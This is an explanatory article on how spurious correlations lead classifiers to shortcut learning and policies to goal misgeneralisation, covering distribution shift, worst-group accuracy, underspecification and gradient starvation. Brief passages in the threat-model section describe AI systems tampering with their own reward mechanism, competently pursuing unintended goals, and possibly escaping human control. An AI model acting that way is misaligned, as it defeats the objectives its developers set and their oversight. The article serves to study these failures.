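# Spurious correlations as a cause of goal misgeneralisation in classifiers and policies

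## Training, changed conditions and the meaning of a threat model

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the training data and the right answer that holds in that data but can fail elsewhere. Neural networks often come to rely on such links because doing so earns a good score in training. A classifier that relies on one mislabels inputs once conditions change. A policy, which chooses actions, can instead show goal misgeneralisation, in which it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something nobody intended, even though the training signal was correct. Machine-learning researchers have long worked on the mislabelling problem, under names such as dataset bias and covariate shift. Interest in goal misgeneralisation is more recent and comes mostly from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want.

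Both failures begin in ordinary training.

### Fitting a classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "dog". Its makers start with a collection of examples, each of which pairs an input *x* with a label *y*, the right answer. Labels may come from existing records, such as whether a patient died within the year, or from people who look at the input and decide. The makers also choose a model, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means finding parameter values that make the formula's answers agree with the labels.

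Training requires a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is, given the label. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists the error rate, the share of examples on which prediction and label disagree, as the most common objective for classification. The error rate is hard to minimise directly because a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves it unchanged. Practitioners therefore let the classifier output a probability for each category and use a smoother loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. For a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives "cat" a probability of 0.1.

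Training then makes the average loss over the *n* training examples as small as it can:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the classifier and ℓ the loss. Statisticians call this quantity the empirical risk and minimising it empirical risk minimisation; a plainer name is "average-error training". The usual algorithm is gradient descent. Each step calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. After very many steps the average loss is small and training stops.

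The formula contains inputs, labels and a measure of how much a rule's predictions differ from the labels, but nothing about why a label is right. If the background of a photograph predicts the label as well as the animal does, a rule that uses the background has the same average error as a rule that uses the animal.

### Fitting a policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It maps an agent's situation, or the history of its observations, to an action or to probabilities over several actions. Chess programs and robot controllers both have policies.

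Reinforcement learning uses no labels. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, a number that says how well things went at that step. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the agent's aim is to choose the policy with the largest sum of expected rewards. A common version counts later rewards for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}\Big]$$

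where π is the policy, *r* the reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weight of future rewards shrinks. The agent does not know at the outset which actions pay. It has to explore, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) puts at the centre of its account, and training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Designers can write the reward as a computer program, or they can train a second network to predict how people would rate a piece of behaviour and use its predictions as the reward.

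Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of reward. It trains a policy to do what a competent person did in many recorded situations. Mathematically, this is the same problem as training a classifier, with the situation as input and the demonstrator's action as label. Large language models are first trained this way, to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that this amounts to imitating how a person would continue the text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning with a reward derived from human ratings. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) model the development of future general-purpose systems on this sequence in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*.

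*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of classifiers and policies in the same way. Training searches a large family of functions from inputs to outputs and keeps one that scores well on the training data. A classifier takes things to label and outputs labels, while a policy takes states or histories of observations and outputs actions. In both cases, the core of the problem is that two parameter settings may both score well in training but behave differently on later inputs, and training may produce either.

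A policy's actions partly determine which situations it meets next, so an agent's own actions can lead it into conditions that its training never covered. A classifier that labels holiday photographs does not affect which photograph it is given next.

### What a good test score leaves open

Developers have long known that a good score on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, since a model with enough parameters can memorise the training examples. Their standard remedy is to keep some examples out of training and measure performance on those. A model that does well in training and badly on the held-out examples has overfitted. *Dive into Deep Learning* compares such a model to a student who does well on practice exams because she has memorised the questions, and then does badly on the real one.

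Testing on fresh examples from the same source detects memorising, but not every kind of false success. Suppose a pupil is preparing for a multiple-choice history test with four options per question. Her teacher takes more trouble over the correct option than the wrong ones, so it is usually the longest. The pupil notices this and always ticks the longest option, which is right in 18 questions out of 20. She scores 90%, while a classmate who has studied the period scores 80%. The school suspects that she has memorised old papers and gives her a fresh one by the same teacher, but she scores about 90% again. When an outside examiner sets a paper whose options are all the same length, she drops to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, while her classmate still scores 80%.

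The length of the option is a cue, a feature that goes along with the right answer without determining it. The historical facts, which the teacher wanted the pupil to use, are the intended feature, and the pupil's habit of ticking the longest option is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example of a student who learns the book by rote and outscores one who understands it. The paper compares this to machine learning, where developers usually make their test set by randomly splitting one collection of data, so the test set has the same regularities as the training set. It illustrates the problem with small pictures in which stars always appear in two of the corners, moons always appear in the other two, and moons are smaller. A classifier can tell the classes apart by shape, by position or by counting white pixels.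 As long as the test pictures come from the same source, test scores cannot distinguish the three rules.

So the pupil's score on a fresh exam paper from the same teacher is evidence that the pupil will do about as well on that teacher's other papers. That is often what a developer needs to know, but the score provides very little evidence of how the pupil would do on papers set by other examiners.

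Researchers call the change of examiner a distribution shift: a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it later meets. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, express it as an inequality between two probability distributions, which in simpler notation reads

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$$

The left-hand side is the probability of input *x* occurring with label *y* in the source of the training data, and the right-hand side is the probability of the same pair where people use the model. Average-error training makes the loss small under the left-hand distribution without taking into account the loss under the right-hand one. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes the assumption that the two are equal as routinely violated in practice.

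Distribution shifts differ in what stays the same. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is trained on photographs and then tested on cartoons. In label shift, the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms don't change. In concept shift, the meaning of the labels changes, just as the word for a soft drink varies across the United States. The outside examiner caused a shift that matters particularly here, in which the history stayed the same and only the link between length and correctness disappeared.

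Sometimes using a model causes the shift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in trainers default. If the lender starts to grant loans on that basis, applicants will learn of it and buy Oxfords, and footwear will stop predicting repayment.

No training method can cope with every shift. The same chapter gives a simple proof. If the pictures stay exactly the same but all the labels swap, so that everything people called a cat is now a dog, nothing in the training data or the new, unlabelled pictures distinguishes this world from one in which nothing changed. Any method that does better than average-error training must therefore assume something about which relations will stay fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives three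 requirements for success. Some relation must hold in both the old and new conditions, the training conditions must vary enough to expose the unstable cues, and the learning rule must favour the stable relation over the shortcut.

That last requirement concerns the learner, not the data. When several rules fit the training data about equally well, which one is learned depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters. The rest is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to settle on some of the fitting rules rather than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to four sources: the structure of the network, the loss function, the optimisation procedure and the training data. As an example of the first, a convolutional network applies the same small detectors all over an image and so has difficulty using position, which makes the position rule for stars and moons hard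 for it to learn. Somewhat confusingly, they include the training data here but elsewhere in the paper reserve "inductive bias" for the assumptions built into the model. The narrower sense is more useful because it separates which rules the data leave open from how the learner settles on one of them.

A learner needs some inductive bias, because without it there would be no basis for choosing one answer over another on an input it had not seen. The practical concern is whether that bias favours the intended feature.

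### A threat model without an attacker

In computer security, a threat model describes what someone wants to protect, who might attack it and by what means. Writers on AI safety use the term more broadly, for a description of what could be harmed, by what route and under which conditions, whether or not there is an attacker. Bengio and colleagues, for example, apply it to reward tampering, in which an AI system gains control of the mechanism that supplies its own reward. They state explicitly that their scenarios do not depend on an AI system that bears people ill will. The harm comes from the system pursuing its goals.

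In this threat model, the training data contain a cue that nearly always accompanies the intended feature. The model learns a rule that relies on the cue and scores well on held-out data. When the cue and the intended feature later stop occurring together, the model follows the cue. The harm depends on the model's job. A diagnostic classifier may miss an illness, and an agent with wide powers may competently carry out a long series of actions toward the wrong end. Bengio and colleagues think the harm could extend to people losing control of advanced AI systems altogether, a much larger claim that needs several further premises.

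Spurious correlations can enter training data without anyone intending harm. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students and then asked for help building a classifier. A classifier could easily have told the two groups apart with near-perfect accuracy, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. The company had wasted a good deal of money, even though the samples were genuine and correctly labelled. The book notes that models can absorb such flaws from their data "without the data scientist actively conspiring, or even being aware."

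Data poisoning is a different threat, in which someone deliberately plants or alters training examples so that the model will misbehave in a way that suits them. A defender can look for the attacker and the tampered examples, but spurious correlations can cause goal misgeneralisation without either.

Spurious correlations that arise without an attacker are in one respect harder to find than planted ones. Checking examples one at a time doesn't reveal them, because the problem is a pattern across the examples, and collecting more data from the same source reproduces that pattern. They are a milder threat in another respect, because nobody is choosing the cue and the moment of failure to do the most damage. Many shortcuts will never do harm, because the conditions that would expose them never arise or because a person checks the output before anything depends on it.

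Developers can make this failure less likely by training on distinguishing cases, where following the cue gives a worse result than following the intended feature. Each one raises the shortcut's average loss but not the intended rule's, or, for a policy, lowers the reward that the shortcut earns. Enough of them make the shortcut score badly, but a few add little to its average loss, and a rule that is wrong on one example in a thousand is hard to tell from a good rule with a little noise in it. Ngo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that training ends before deployment begins. If it continues, distinguishing cases met in use can also correct the model, but only after it has made mistakes on them.

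## What makes a correlation spurious

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task the designers intend and the range of conditions the model must work in. The pupil's habit of ticking the longest option was a fault only because the school wanted her to know history and because someone else wrote the next exam.

### The task and the range of conditions

Statisticians use the word in a different sense. They call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other and the correlation comes from chance or from a third variable that affects both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Large tides and bright nights go together because the phase of the moon affects both. The correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense because neither causes the other, but the brightness of the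 night would still predict the tide fairly well.

Machine-learning researchers seldom apply that standard. Bell and Wang classified 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and found only 12 that defined spuriousness in causal terms. They found 126 papers that objected to a correlation because it fails on new data, 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, 80 because it does harm and 53 because a person would not use it, with some papers giving more than one reason. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what developers or users intend and expect. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, similarly call it a "problem-specific judgement" for each analyst to make.

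I think this is right about the data alone, which don't determine what anyone wants from them. But once the designers have stated a task and a range of conditions, whether a correlation holds throughout that range is a matter of fact, and they can be wrong about it. So for a given task and range, a correlation between a cue and the label (or the reward) is spurious if the cue does not determine the right answer and the correlation, though present in training, weakens, vanishes or reverses somewhere in the range. For example, a model trained on clear nights could use moonlight to predict the tide, but that correlation is spurious if the model must also work on cloudy nights.

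Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the idea a mathematical form. A feature Φ has a stable link with the label if, for any value *h* of the feature, the expected label is the same in every pair of conditions *e* and *e′* in the range:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{e} \mid \Phi(X^{e}) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

This quantity can change merely because one class becomes more common, even for a good feature, so Veitch and colleagues compare only conditions with the same label frequencies.

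Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on which conditions the range includes, and Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify them. If the range had no limits, every correlation would be spurious, because every correlation fails under some conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues allow conditions to change anything except how the label depends, on average, on its direct causes. Bell and Wang object that people almost never know the causal structure of real data. In practice, a developer has to make more mundane decisions, such as whether the classifier must work in another city or on another continent.

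### How such links arise

Veitch and colleagues use online reviews to show two ways in which a cue and a label can become linked without either causing the other. One is a common cause, such as the type of product reviewed. Suppose a shop wants to predict from a review's text how many readers will vote it helpful. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothing, and book reviews may also attract more votes. Cheerful reviews then get more votes, even though cheerfulness does not cause the votes. The link disappears in a shop that sells only clothing, because cheerfulness no longer indicates a book review.

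The other is selection, in which the way people gather the data creates the link. Suppose there are 100 horror films and 100 romantic comedies, half of each are good, and a data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews. The data set ends up with 20 horror films, all of them good, and 90 romantic comedies, 45 of them good. A model that learns from this data to rate horror highly will be wrong about half the time on horror films in general. Arjovsky and colleagues also trace their leading example to selection. Most pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, so a network can tell the animals apart by the colour of the ground.

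The label can also cause the cue. Suppose that warehouse staff put a red sticker on every parcel they find damaged, and someone later photographs the parcels to train a damage detector. The detector can learn to look for stickers. Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example, in which a quantity *Y* equals its cause plus noise of variance σ², and a third quantity equals *Y* plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of *Y* gives the cause a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and the effect a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, these are about 0.09 and 0.91. The effect gets nearly all the weight because it tracks *Y* more closely than the cause does. If something else sets the value of the effect in new conditions, the prediction error can be arbitrarily large.

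Some researchers would not call this last kind spurious. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) remarks that a correlation is not spurious if it arises because the label causes the features. That is a reasonable use of the word, since a rash is good evidence of the disease that causes it. On the definition used here, the sticker is spurious if the detector must also work in warehouses that don't use stickers. The rash is spurious only if the model must also diagnose patients in whom it does not show.

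The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also lists sampling noise as a source of spurious correlations. In a small sample, a cue may match the label by chance.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A model that relies on a cue can have high average accuracy, because the cases where the cue misleads it are rare. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) therefore sorts examples into groups, one for each combination of label and cue. Its Waterbirds data set consists of birds cut out of photographs and placed on new backgrounds. It has four groups, which combine two kinds of bird (waterbird and landbird) with two kinds of background (water and land). Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

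Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst. The gap is the difference between the worst group's error and the average error:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{g} R_g - R_{\text{avg}}$$

where *R* with subscript *g* is the error in group *g*. Sagawa and colleagues used average-error training on Waterbirds, on photographs of celebrities and on pairs of sentences, where the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. On new examples from the same source, the errors were as follows.

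| Task | Cue | Average error | Worst-group error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 2.7% | 40.0% | 37.3 |
| Blond or dark hair | Gender | 5.2% | 58.9% | 53.7 |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "never" | 17.5% | 34.3% | 16.8 |

The same networks were at least 99.9% accurate on the training examples, even in the worst group. They had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones, so a developer who looked only at training scores would have missed the problem, even after splitting the scores by group.

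Worst-group accuracy also gives a guarantee if the proportions of the groups later change but the contents of each group do not. The model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them.

The measure has two weaknesses. Someone has to suspect the cue before they can form the groups, and a group may do badly for another reason, such as blurrier pictures. A more direct test changes only the cue. Veitch and colleagues give the example of swapping "tasty Mexican food" for "tasty Indian food" in a review and checking that a sentiment classifier gives the same answer. This kind of test matters particularly for policies. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that choose between tools such as web search and a code interpreter. A cue in the prompt may lead an agent to make a pointless search,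 ignore the results and still answer correctly, so its accuracy need not drop in any group. The study therefore compares how often the agent uses the tool on the same questions with and without the cue.

### An example in numbers

Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, and half the photographs show each. All the labels are correct, because the photographer wrote down the animal on the spot. The intended feature is the animal's shape, but distance and fog obscure it, so the visible shape agrees with the label only 90% of the time. The cue is the background, grass for cows and sand for camels, which agrees with the label 95% of the time. The two are independent given the label, meaning that among the cows, and likewise among the camels, a misleading shape is equally common on both backgrounds.

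The weight of a piece of evidence that is right with probability *p* is its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This is about 2.2 for the shape and 2.9 for the background. Because the two are independent given the label and the animals are equally common, the best possible predictor simply adds them up:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cow} \mid s, b)}{P(\text{camel} \mid s, b)} \approx 2.2\,s + 2.9\,b$$

Here *s* is +1 if the shape looks like a cow's and −1 if it looks like a camel's, and *b* is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The predictor answers "cow" if the total is positive. Since the weight on *b* (2.9) is larger than the weight on *s* (2.2), the total always has the same sign as *b*. The shape affects how confident the predictor is, but never its answer. When shape and background disagree, the background indicates the correct animal about 68% of the time.

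In 1,000 photographs, the counts come out like this:

| Shape | Background | Photographs | Best predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 855 | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 45 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Wrong |

The background gives the wrong answer in 50 photographs, and the shape gives the right answer in 45 of those, the distinguishing cases. In another 95 photographs, the background is right and the shape is wrong. A learner that switched from background to shape would correct 45 errors and make 95 new ones, so training on average error penalises using shape, which is the rule the designers wanted.

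The background is the best predictor in training, where it scores 95%. It scores 50% in a zoo where the ground has nothing to do with the animal, and 5% in a region where the link reverses, with 95% of cows on sand and 95% of camels on grass. The shape alone scores 90% in all three places. Even a modest shift can make the shape the better predictor, because the background loses its advantage as soon as it agrees with the label less than 90% of the time.

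Measuring accuracy within each group reveals the problem even without a distribution shift. The predictor is always right in the two large groups, cows on grass and camels on sand, which have 475 photographs each, and always wrong in the two small groups, which have 25 each. Its worst-group accuracy is 0% and its gap is 95 points, whereas the shape rule scores 90% in every group and has no gap.

Arjovsky and colleagues ran a close equivalent of this on a real network. They trained it to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but flipped the label at random in a quarter of cases, so the digit agreed with the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each picture red or green so that the colour agreed with the label in 80% of one batch of training pictures, 90% of another, and only 10% of the test pictures. The network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test,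 where guessing would score about 50%. A network given the same pictures in grey scored about 73% on both.

Two changes to the example make the learner's choice harder to explain. Without the fog, the shape agrees with the label in every photograph, while the background still agrees in 95%. The best predictor now ignores the background, and a learner that still relies on it loses accuracy in training. Waterbirds comes close to this, because the labels follow from the bird itself. Removing the 50 photographs with odd backgrounds as well leaves every cow on grass and every camel on sand. The shape and background rules then both score 100%, and no photograph distinguishes them. Two of the four groups are empty, so nobody can calculate worst-group accuracy from the training data. This is underspecification, where several different rules fit the data equally well. The next section explains why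 learners often choose the cue in both situations, although nothing in the data requires it.

### Cases that test the definition

Background is sometimes legitimate evidence. A ranger who sorts pictures from fixed cameras in one reserve can reasonably use the habitat, and so can a classifier, until someone moves the cameras. What counts as background also depends on the task. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of a person holding up a fish, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The photograph is labelled "tench", a kind of fish, and only the fish counts as relevant because ImageNet's 1,000 labels include "tench" but not "angler". Similarly, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, treat the colour of a film's poster as a shortcut to its genre. Studios presumably choose those colours partly to signal the genre, so colour seems to be fair evidence for sorting posters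 but poor evidence for classifying plots. In the method that Chung and colleagues propose, the user's instruction determines which evidence the model should use.

A cue can also be a real means to the goal. Suppose a courier firm rewards an agent for each parcel it delivers. Vans need fuel, so the agent learns to collect it. Fuel does cause deliveries, so the statistician would not call this correlation spurious. But if the agent has learned that more fuel is always better, it may keep filling cans at a well-stocked depot while parcels wait. Extra fuel led to extra deliveries in training only because fuel was scarce. The keys-and-chests game in a later section has the same structure.

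Veitch and colleagues describe a correlation between a reviewer's enthusiasm and a review's helpfulness that is only partly causal. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which makes it more helpful, but enthusiasm also correlates with helpfulness because it is a sign that the product is a book. Veitch and colleagues call an association "purely spurious" only if, once the enthusiasm is known, the parts of the text it does not affect are enough to predict the label. Many real cues will not meet that standard, and ignoring such a cue altogether discards some useful information.

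The hardest cases are predictive patterns that people cannot see. Changing a picture's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice can make a network that had correctly recognised a panda label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that they come from "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the label very well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. Many researchers had at first taken them for a kind of malfunction. In one experiment, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered pictures so that a network mistook them for another class, labelled them as that class and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network did well on ordinary photographs, as Buckner (2020) reports in *Adversarial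 Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Removing the invisible patterns from the training data made networks harder to fool but also less accurate.

These patterns hold up on ordinary photographs, so they are not spurious for the task of labelling such photographs. They become spurious if the range of conditions includes images whose pixels someone has tampered with. Not all adversarial examples rely on such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit the blind spots of one trained network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes invisible patterns that are tied to meaningful ones from those that are artefacts of how people made the data set. The artefacts are the most likely to disappear in other data.

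Buckner connects the debate to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, so past observations support both descriptions equally, though the two lead to different predictions. Goodman thought that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practice. The last version of the cows and camels has the same form, with two rules that fit all the evidence but give different answers later. Buckner worries that some of the invisible patterns may be like lens flares, which can help with prediction but reflect the instrument rather than the thing being observed. He argues that the field needs a theory of which patterns are like this.

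### Overfitting, label noise and social bias

A fresh sample from the same source reveals overfitting. Bell and Wang, for example, describe a correlation between the phase of the moon and air quality that vanished when they drew a new sample. In the cow and camel example, however, the background rule scores 95% on any number of fresh samples. Overfitting and spurious correlation can occur together, as in the networks that fitted all 56 waterbirds on land and still did badly on new examples from their worst group.

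Label noise, meaning that some labels are wrong, can make a model more likely to rely on a spurious correlation, because random errors lower the agreement between the intended feature and the label. In the coloured digits, the digit would have predicted the label perfectly without the random flips. The cows and camels had fog but no label noise, and the model still relied on the cue. Errors can also follow the cue, as when the people who write the labels go by the background themselves. The training signal is then wrong, and a model that uses the background has learned what the labels taught it.

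Social bias and spurious correlation overlap, but each can occur without the other. In the celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and a classifier that uses gender to guess hair colour is relying on a spurious correlation that, as Bell and Wang note, is unlikely to do much harm. Minority groups are the target of a great deal of online abuse, so the link between mentions of those groups and abusive posts is stable and may not break under any shift. A filter that relies on this link will still wrongly remove harmless posts that use words such as "gay" or "lesbian". Worst-group accuracy detects this failure without any change in conditions, provided that evaluators treat harmless posts that mention a minority as a separate group.

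## Why training settles on the correlated cue

A network can come to rely on a correlated cue for three reasons, and each version of the cows and camels example shows one. In foggy photographs, the background predicts the label better than the animal's shape does, so any learner that minimises average error will use it. In clear photographs where every animal appears against its usual background, both cues fit the data equally well, so something other than the data determines which one the network uses. In clear photographs with a few exceptions, the shape is the better predictor, but a network may still rely on the background because it learns the background sooner. Real cases often combine these reasons, but the distinction matters because more photographs from the same source can help only if they favour the shape.

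### The cue belongs to the best prediction

Training gives some weight to any cue that adds information, even a weak one. Suppose a classifier uses only the shape, which is right 90% of the time, and gives its answer a probability of 90%. Suppose also that the background agrees with the label in only 60% of photographs. Among the photographs where the shape looks like a cow's, about 93% of those on grass show cows, but only 86% of those on sand do. The classifier's 90% is therefore slightly too low on grass and slightly too high on sand. Giving the background a little weight lowers the average loss, and gradient descent keeps adding weight until the probabilities match the frequencies, at a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A strong cue can outweigh the shape, as the 95% background did in the previous section.

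More photographs from the same source only fix the cue's weight more precisely, because the rule with the lowest average loss comes ever closer to the best predictor for that source. (A later section describes a similar result for training on human preferences, which holds even with unlimited data.)

The data can justify some reliance on a cue, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes this as one of two standard explanations for reliance on cues. This explanation needs no theory of neural networks and implies no defect in the learner, so a test of whether networks rely on cues too much has to subtract the reliance that the data justify. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) does this with a measure called shortcut bias. It gives a trained network a grid of artificial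 inputs, scores from −1 to 1 how far the network's answers follow the cue rather than the intended feature, and subtracts the score of the statistically best classifier.

### Several rules fit the data

The clear photographs without exceptions are a case of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats underspecification as a general problem for trust in machine learning.

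A very small model shows how training chooses anyway. Let the label *y* be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The shape gives the signal *y*, and the background gives the signal *By*, where *B* is how large the background's signal is compared with the shape's. The classifier adds the two signals up with a weight for each:

$$\text{score} = w_c\, y + w_s\, B y = y\,(w_c + B w_s)$$

The loss depends only on the sum in the brackets, so very different pairs of weights can give the same loss. But each step of gradient descent changes the weights in a fixed proportion, adding *Bg* to the background's weight whenever it adds *g* to the shape's.

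If both weights start at zero, the background's weight is always *B* times the shape's, and its contribution to the score is *B*² times as large. With *B* = 3, the background contributes nine times as much as the shape, and the classifier will label every cow on sand a camel. With *B* = 1/3, the shape contributes nine times as much as the background, and the classifier will label every such cow correctly. Training accuracy is perfect in both cases, and the different results on cows on sand come from the size of the signal, which has nothing to do with the task.

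If the weights start at random values instead, *Bw*<sub>c</sub> − *w*<sub>s</sub> keeps its starting value throughout training, because every step adds *Bg* to both terms. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can therefore end with different rules when the starting values are large compared with what training adds. A later section describes an experiment of this kind with 1,000 agents. More photographs from the same source don't change this, because the background equals *B* times the shape in those too.

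Geirhos and colleagues propose applying Morgan's Canon, a principle from animal psychology, to machine learning. The principle warns against crediting an animal with a higher faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour. They argue that, similarly, a good score is no evidence of a sophisticated ability if a shortcut could have produced it. They recommend testing a baseline model that does not use the intended feature. If a classifier that sees only backgrounds scores nearly as well as one that sees whole photographs, the second classifier's score is weak evidence that it recognises animals.

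### The network learns the cue first

Networks' reliance on the correlated cue is puzzling when the data favour the intended feature, as in Waterbirds. An explanation has to cover why a network learns the cue first and why further training does not correct this.

The usual explanation for why networks learn the cue first is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit simple functions before complicated ones. A network can recognise grass by its colour and texture, whereas a cow can stand, lie down or face the camera. Hermann and colleagues use a broader notion, availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from the input, regardless of how reliably that feature predicts the label. They built artificial data in which they could set availability and reliability independently. Each input was a list of 100 numbers made from two hidden quantities,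 the intended feature and the cue. The intended feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, the cue agreed no more often than that, and the experimenters could multiply the cue's signal by any factor.

Hermann and colleagues found that when the cue and the intended feature were equally reliable, networks relied more on the one with the larger signal. When the cue's signal was large enough, they relied mainly on the cue even though it was less reliable. With a cue that was right 85% of the time and had a signal 64 times as large, the bias toward the cue grew as layers were added. The bias was also larger in networks with nonlinear units, while linear networks showed little. In the small linear model above, by contrast, the size of the signal decided the outcome. The difference is presumably that Hermann and colleagues' data were noisy enough to have a single best rule, which a linear model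 reaches whatever the size of the signals.

The same pattern appeared in pictures that each contained a circle and a square whose colours carried the two quantities. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the larger object even when it was the less reliable guide. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, so this preference for size may explain much of why networks rely on them.

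Availability and reliability are less separate than the definition suggests. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a cue while varying its correlation with the label, and found that availability rose with the correlation. The measure also missed one of two shortcuts in Waterbirds, a cue that the network learned more slowly than the birds early in training. Most of the Waterbirds pictures show landbirds, and this imbalance also acted as a shortcut, which complicates the result.

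### Gradient starvation

The loss function explains why the network does not correct itself. With two-class cross-entropy, an example's gradient is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. Examples that the model already classifies correctly and confidently therefore barely change the weights, whichever cue it uses.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 clear photographs, 950 with the usual background for their class and 50 with the opposite one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the network learns all it can from the background before it starts learning from the shape. It then gives a probability of 95% to the class that usually goes with the background.

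| | Push per usual photograph | Push per exception | Total push towards shape | Total push towards background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500 | 450 |
| Background learned | 0.05 | 0.95 | 95 | 0 |

At the start, every photograph pushes the network towards the shape, because the shape is always right. Once the network classifies most of them correctly from the background, this push falls to about a fifth of its initial strength. If λ is the share of exceptions, the remaining push is 2λ(1 − λ) per photograph. With one exception in a thousand, it is about 0.002, or 250 times weaker than at the start. With no exceptions, the network grows ever more confident in the background, and the push towards the shape shrinks towards zero. Starvation then merges into underspecification, because the cue is never wrong in the data.

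The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which considered one feature present in every example of a class and another present in only some of them, and showed that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) gave it a general definition. Let *z*₂ be how strongly the trained network responds to feature 2, and *s*₁ the strength of feature 1 in the network at the start of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger would leave the network less responsive to feature 2:

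$$\frac{\mathrm{d} z_2^{*}}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that training settles on the stronger of two features when they are weakly coupled. The proof covers two-class problems and uses the neural tangent kernel approximation, which describes networks so wide that their parameters barely move during training, making the output nearly a linear function of the parameters. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" in this theory combines how reliable a feature is with how available it is.

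A small change in the data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small network to separate two classes of points on a plane, with a curved boundary that depended on both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, until a straight line could just separate the classes using the horizontal coordinate. The network no longer used the vertical coordinate at all, and longer training, several standard remedies for overfitting and a different optimiser did not change this. The researchers add that this effect, called gradient starvation, can be useful, because ignoring weaker features protects against overfitting if the dominant feature also holds in new conditions.

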